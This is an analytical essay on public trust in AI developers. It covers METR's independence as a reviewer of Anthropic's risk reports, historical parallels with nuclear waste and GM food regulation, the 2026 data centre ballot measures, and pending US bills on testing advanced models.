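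Someone who distrusts Anthropic now has to trust METR, which admits that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Whether this is an improvement depends on METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

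METR seems independent in its published reviews of Anthropic. In an October 2025 review, METR (2025) judged the company's redactions justified on balance. The following May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from that July's models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

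That last review also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of the August report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was arguably accurate, but only someone with the private version could see how much uncertainty it left out.

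Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR could report the change but couldn't overrule it. It also noted that criticising redactions might lose it future access to companies. A bank supervisor doesn't face that risk because it has a legal right to enter the bank.

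A British House of Commons committee tried to see the missing evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full assessment on 27 November. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the refusal makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply of the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition before public safety.

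Commercial secrecy is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that offers confidentiality. Because the evidence could still leak, even an honest company with valuable secrets might refuse, so a refusal is only slight evidence of bad motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get it. He also backed a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the company, which would no longer leave it to decide whether to disclose.

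### Whether labels and audits raise trust

Experiments on AI labels have had mixed results. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people selected to resemble the census population. A certification label raised their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially where a mistake could do serious harm. In separate interviews, people thought a label could ease worries about data protection but was less suited to worries about how well a system performs.

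*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which trust seals had no general effect on trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This may explain why an outside review such as METR's reassures specialists more than the public, since people who have never heard of METR have little reason to be reassured by its approval.

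Neither experiment tested a law, a penalty or an evaluator inside a company. In Just Capital's August survey of 1,000 adults, 55% said slowing AI development to evaluate each release more carefully would increase their trust in AI models. Like Slovic's students, they were predicting their own reactions. Whether real inspections would increase trust is still unknown.

### Whether more trust is the right goal

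A seal that doesn't raise public trust has failed only if that was its purpose. An inspection that catches a dangerous model is useful even if nobody outside the company hears of it, and a seal does harm if it makes people comfortable with a dangerous model. Bearth and Siegrist question the common assumption in risk research that more public trust is always good. With natural hazards, for example, *The Risk Perception Paradox* (Wachinger, Renn and colleagues, 2013) describes how people who trust the authorities to protect them may do less to prepare for a disaster themselves.

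In her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to everyone else, so a campaign simply to increase trust makes no sense. Institutions should instead try to be trustworthy, which means competent, honest and reliable, and give people evidence they can use to judge this. She doubts that transparency is enough, because publishing more documents reduces secrecy but doesn't prevent deception, and most readers can't assess large amounts of information. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how disclosure can fall short, because it told readers less than the company could have said in the same number of words.

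O'Neill's standard is hard to meet for AI. Few people could judge METR's evidence even if Anthropic published all of it, so they would still need someone to do it for them. But they can judge simpler facts about that person, such as who pays them, whether they have ever criticised the company, and whether the company can dismiss them.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003) offered a less demanding ideal, critical trust, in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*. They analysed British opinions of how the government handled five risks and found that general trust and scepticism were separate dimensions, so someone can rely on an institution and still doubt what it says. Pidgeon and colleagues have since defended this combination as healthier than unquestioning acceptance. Just Capital's daily AI users seem to show this kind of trust. They rely on AI more than anyone, yet 78% of them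 support pausing or slowing development to allow closer evaluation, compared with 72% of all respondents. The sample was not random and the gap is small, but the result shows that people can use AI heavily and still be critical of it.

Distrust is accurate when people expect a company to mislead them about as often as it does. Nobody knows that rate for AI developers, because outsiders have checked so few of their claims. Until they have checked more, how much distrust is sensible depends on the claim. A claim that an outsider has tested deserves less doubt than one that nobody could test.

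Distrust is useful when it leads to a demand that the company can meet. Byrne asked for a particular document by a particular date, under conditions that addressed the company's stated objection. If Anthropic supplies it, the committee will be better informed, and its trust in the company may rise or fall.

Distrust that no evidence could change keeps people from using sound information. A hospital that dismisses every warning from an AI company as marketing may ignore one about a flaw in software it uses. Blanket distrust also weakens the reward for openness that Eiser and White found. If the public treated an admission and a cover-up alike, a company with bad test results would have less reason to publish them.

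## How public distrust reaches law: nuclear power, modified food and AI

Distrust affects policy only when someone with the power to vote, sue, veto or refuse a permit acts on it, so the same level of public worry has led to very different laws in different places. In the United States, distrust helped stop a nuclear waste project that the responsible agency had defended for more than twenty years.

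### Yucca Mountain

The US government planned to bury spent fuel from the country's nuclear reactors at Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert. A 1982 law required the Department of Energy to compare several sites, but in 1987 Congress ordered it to study only this one. Most specialists thought deep burial was safe, but Slovic wrote in his 1993 paper on trust and democracy that political opposition had brought the project almost to a halt. He attributed much of this to distrust of the department, which also ran the country's nuclear weapons plants, several of which had contaminated their surroundings. Federal officials had also once assured people downwind of the Nevada bomb tests that the fallout was harmless, which gave Nevadans another reason for doubt.

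The nuclear industry ran a large advertising campaign to change Nevadans' minds about the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) concluded in *The Nevada Initiative* that it failed mainly because people didn't trust the sponsors enough to believe them. The industry's plans to influence opinion covertly also became public. In 2005 the Department of Energy disclosed emails in which government scientists discussed making up quality-assurance records for the site. Among the students Slovic had surveyed, falsified records damaged trust more than any other item.

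The favourable safety review of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository came too late to revive the project. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project the following year. By January 2015, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had finished their review and found that the design met the safety requirements, though the Department of Energy still lacked some land and water rights.

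Distrust only partly explains why the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository stalled. When Congress chose the Nevada site in 1987, the other two finalists were in Texas and Washington, the home states of the House speaker and majority leader. Nevada had a tiny delegation and no reactors. Nevadans could resent that choice even if they trusted the Energy Department's scientists. The state later gained power in Congress through Harry Reid, who led the Senate majority from 2007 to 2015 and made stopping the project a priority. Utilities could also keep storing spent fuel at their reactors, so the delay never forced a decision, although it has cost taxpayers more than $10 billion in damages.

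The same department opened a repository for weapons waste in New Mexico in 1999. The nearby town of Carlsbad wanted the jobs, and an independent group of scientists had reviewed the work on the state's behalf for two decades. So distrust of the department wasn't enough by itself to stop Yucca Mountain, though it was probably necessary.

### The comparison with France

France got about 73% of its electricity from nuclear power in the early 1990s, and the United States got just over a fifth. French and American respondents saw similar risks in nuclear power and nuclear waste, according to survey evidence in Slovic's 1993 paper, so less fear among the French does not explain the difference. The French had more trust in the scientists, companies and officials who ran the industry, and were more willing to leave decisions to them. They also saw a greater need for nuclear energy and more economic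 benefit from it.

Trust is one of several possible explanations for the difference. France had little oil or gas of its own, and after the 1973 oil crisis its government launched a huge reactor programme without a vote in parliament. A single state-owned utility built the reactors to standard designs, and opponents had few hearings or courts in which to delay the programme. American reactors belonged to dozens of utilities, which began cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 because electricity demand was slowing and costs were rising. The survey also came after France had built most of its reactors, so French trust may partly reflect the programme's success.

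Even in France, trust in the state had limits. In 1990 the government suspended its search for a nuclear waste site after protests in the four areas it was investigating. People who accepted the nuclear programme were not necessarily willing to live near its waste, and residents had much more influence over a local drilling site than over national energy policy.

### Modified food after mad cow disease

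Distrust of food regulators affected law across Europe. Vets discovered mad cow disease (BSE) in British cattle in November 1986. According to James and Marks, newspapers raised the possibility of human infection as early as 1988, and the disease appeared in cats in 1990. The government and the beef industry were still issuing "no-risk" messages in late 1995. After ministers admitted a possible link to a fatal human illness in March 1996, consumption of British beef fell by 40%.

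The first large shipments of American modified soya reached Europe that autumn. Shoppers again had to rely on official assurances that a change in food production was harmless, as they had with BSE, although BSE has nothing to do with genetic modification. From October 1998 the European Union approved no new modified crops. In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The moratorium lasted until May 2004. By then the EU required a safety assessment of each crop, and labels on food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was modified.

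American regulators chose a more permissive approach before any of this happened. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided that most modified foods needed no special approval and invited companies to consult it voluntarily. National labelling became compulsory only in 2022. Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues (1999) found in *Worlds Apart?* that Americans trusted their food regulators more than Europeans trusted theirs, which fits the idea that distrust explains the difference.

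The timing and the politics complicate that account. Britain had the worst BSE scandal, yet its government favoured modified crops and was not among the five that blocked approvals. France was one of the five, and it had its own scandal over blood products contaminated with HIV, so distrust may still have mattered there. But EU voting rules let a minority of governments stall an approval, and European farmers had less to gain from the first modified crops than American farmers did. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned hard against modified food, and supermarkets responded by removing modified ingredients from their own brands. After that, food companies had little reason to lobby for approvals.

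Even when governments judge the same product, it is hard to separate the effect of distrust from their other reasons for regulating it. Since 1994, farmers in the United States have used a hormone that makes cows produce more milk. The EU banned it from January 2000. According to James and Marks, the EU based its ban on animal health, citing udder infections, lameness and reactions to the injections, not on danger to people. The EU also had a milk surplus and was limiting production at the time, so the hormone offered it little benefit.

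European law also outlasted the distrust that may have helped create it. British confidence in those responsible for biotechnology had recovered to 50% by 2002, above its 1996 level, but the moratorium continued for two more years and the strict rules are still in force. Although the confidence figures cover only Britain, they suggest that companies can't count on a law being repealed once the public trusts them more.

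### What stands between opinion and AI law

Large majorities of Americans want more oversight of AI, but most of them care more about other issues. Navigator Research asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue in the survey gained as much that year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

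In the same October survey, 66% wanted more regulation of AI. People who chose AI as a priority could make up at most about a third of that group. A legislator who does nothing about AI therefore risks annoying many voters but losing few. Answers to the priority question also don't show why people chose AI, and some were probably thinking about jobs rather than trust in the companies.

To turn distrust into law, people also need something specific to oppose or refuse. Nevadans could oppose the nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, and European shoppers could refuse food with genetically modified ingredients. AI developers don't need a town's permission to train or release a language model, but they usually need local approval to build a data centre, which houses the computers that run the model.

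Party control has blocked national rules more directly. President Trump opposed AI regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Congress had no consensus in mid-September. Public disapproval hadn't changed that, although Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, so Republican legislators faced less pressure from their own voters than Democrats did.

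Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January. Writing for the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president can still veto any AI bill, and hopes this will lead to lighter rules. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which Democrats can't reach without many Republicans.

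The AI industry has spent heavily on politics, though not all on one side. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic has given $20 million to a rival group that wants stronger safeguards. Money probably has more influence in Congress, where a few committee members can stop a bill, than in dozens of separate town votes.

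Advertising has done little to improve the image of data centres. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports that Meta spent more than $6 million on a folksy campaign in late 2025. Kennedy's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30% in January 2026 to 49% in August. The share who thought them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%. Opinion might have worsened more without the campaign, but the result resembles the industry's failure in Nevada.

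These obstacles suggest that voters who distrust AI developers will be more likely to block local projects than to push for testing of advanced models. They will probably also prefer simple bans to rules that rely on what companies report, since they are unlikely to trust the reports.

### The data centre votes

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the industry lost all but one. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC describing all 41 as measures to restrict construction. But the detailed count in Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) shows that 13 of them would have favoured or expressed support for data centres, and voters rejected all 13.

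| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval of large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Failed |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Failed |
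| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

Ohio accounts for 21 of the 41 measures, so the record is less national than it looks. Nine of the 41 had no legal force. Measures are also likely to reach the ballot in places where many people already object. But voters had also favoured limits in all six earlier votes that year. Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

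The votes alone do not show whether people distrust AI developers. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports on a May survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises AI companies. Only 8% of those who opposed a data centre near their home knew of one nearby, which Axios takes as a sign that opposition to data centres expresses anger about AI. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey finds AI skepticism is fueling opposition* (2026) says the same survey linked opposition to distrust of AI and large technology companies. Miquel Vila, an analyst at the research project Data Center Watch, told Fortune of such opponents, "What they oppose is AI".

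The 8% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey asked about a new data centre near the respondent's home, and people can worry about their own water and electricity without already living near one. Polls also disagree on how many people object. Milltown found 38% in favour of a local data centre and 34% against. In the same month, Gallup found seven in ten against, including 48% strongly (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Gallup asked about an "AI data center", and the added "AI" may explain some of the gap. If so, feelings about AI do affect some people's answers.

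Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about AI safety, makes the most detailed case that opposition to data centres is mainly about the buildings themselves. When Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words, between 14% and 27% mentioned AI, depending on how much two of its categories overlap. People also seem to like the companies. Only 5% strongly disapproved of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are popular with people who live near them. Masley admits that his explanation is convenient for him, since he thinks many of the claims about water and electricity are wrong. People may give a local reason because it is easier to defend at a public meeting than a dislike of technology firms.

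A survey that didn't ask people for their reasons suggests the same. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans about how various large projects would affect their area and whether they would support them. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centres averaged 0.51, compared with 0.37 for petrochemical plants, 0.57 for car factories and 0.61 for online retailers' warehouses. The expected effect on quality of life predicted support for a data centre nearly three times as well as anything else measured, including electricity prices. But the survey didn't measure trust in the developer, so it can't show how much including trust would have improved the prediction.

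Opinion on data centres also changed too quickly for distrust of AI companies alone to explain it. Masley cites two polls by the news site Heatmap in which registered voters were evenly split on a local data centre in August 2025, but 71% opposed one the following May. Trust in leading AI brands fell by less than two points over roughly the same period. Years of news stories about power and water, followed by many proposals for new data centres, better explain the timing.

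*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues instead that people object to data centers because they distrust AI, technology companies and big money, and because they dislike new construction in general. Its comparison with power lines most clearly supports the last explanation. Transmission lines are almost as unpopular in polls as coal plants, though they pollute far less and have nothing to do with AI.

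Distrust probably matters most when people judge a developer's promises. Third Way's *What's in It for Me*, which reports on an online focus group of 100 swing voters, found scepticism about data centres "rooted more in distrust than ideology". The participants feared higher bills and depleted water. A company can promise to pay for its own power, but residents can't check that promise before the data centre is built, so a vote about electricity bills depends partly on whether they believe the company.

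Many opponents say they would accept compensation. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people who didn't support a local data centre how much money would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only more than $1 million. People give unreliable answers about hypothetical payments, but someone who wanted to stop AI itself would have little reason to settle for $10,000. The 22% may better indicate how many object on principle, and it happens to fall within the range of those who mentioned AI to Gallup.

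### Rules for advanced models

Public distrust of AI may have led lawmakers to focus on blocking data centres rather than testing models. By June local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums on data centres in 38 states, according to Fortune, while the federal government had only just asked companies to let it examine their models. An executive order that month gave the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*), but the process was voluntary (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*).

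Federal policy continued to rely on agreements with the companies. At the end of September the White House announced another order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord calls for the leading companies to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promised board reviews and control standards, with deadlines in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Because the companies will choose and pay the auditors, the audits are unlikely to reassure people who already distrust the companies.

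Congress had meanwhile moved towards compulsory testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with the ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar and the law Amodei outlined in November.

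| Proposal | Who would check the models | Who could stop one | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban | A new federal agency | The agency, with superintelligence illegal outright | Introduced in September, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval | New Senate bill, not passed |
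| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The regulator | Revised House bill, not passed |
| Amodei's proposal | Outside auditors and evaluators inside the companies | The government | An essay, not a bill |

None of the three testing bills would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because it would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Its evaluators and pace limits overlap with Amodei's plan, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes that plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. All the bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would then take another 18 months to come into effect.

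The prediction is right about which restrictions became binding first in most places. A town can ban a data centre in one evening, while Congress has not passed any of the testing bills. But the prediction is wrong to assume that local bans and testing laws compete for support. Voting against a data centre doesn't reduce anyone's support for testing, and the testing bills appeared within a month of the ballot measures. If most voters were thinking about utility bills and water, their opposition to data centres did not start as a demand for model testing.

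It also isn't proven that public distrust caused the bills. Within a few months, legislators had heard warnings from AI executives, seen models break into real companies' systems and watched AI become a bigger issue for voters. In June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 because of security officials' fears, not the public's, and most Americans didn't know enough about the dispute to have an opinion.

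### Bans and company reports

Of the 27 measures that passed on 3 November, 20 were full bans, partial bans or moratoriums. This may be weaker support for the second prediction than it seems, because voters can only answer yes or no to a ballot measure, which suits a ban better than a detailed system of inspection. Voters also approved other forms of control when these were offered. Grove City, Ohio, passed a measure that requires voter approval for any project that covers more than 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or needs more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Like the local board in Slovic's study, the measure leaves such projects possible but lets residents refuse them.

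The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to a simple ban on advanced AI. According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would outlaw systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that broke the law could face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill would only pause other advanced AI, until a new agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

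Some of its supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence could go "extremely wrong". An employee can trust their colleagues' honesty and still think nobody should build superintelligence. This agrees with the 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues, in which distrust of companies was linked to support for bans only through perceived risk.

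The laws already in force are the strongest evidence against the second prediction. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their most advanced models. Distrustful voters should find such rules useless, yet the rules passed before any ban on advanced AI came close. They are cheaper for companies to follow than a ban, and legislators can pass them without deciding how dangerous a model must be before someone stops it. The companies' influence and the difficulty of writing a ban probably mattered more here than the public's preferences.

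Anthropic (2026) proposed a national framework in June that kept such disclosure but added outside evaluators. The newer congressional bills rely even less on companies, assigning testing to government evaluators or independent organisations. This approach is closer to what most Americans choose when a poll offers both standards and a ban, and it addresses voters' distrust of companies without stopping the technology. Legislators who support it still need a Republican president to sign it or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
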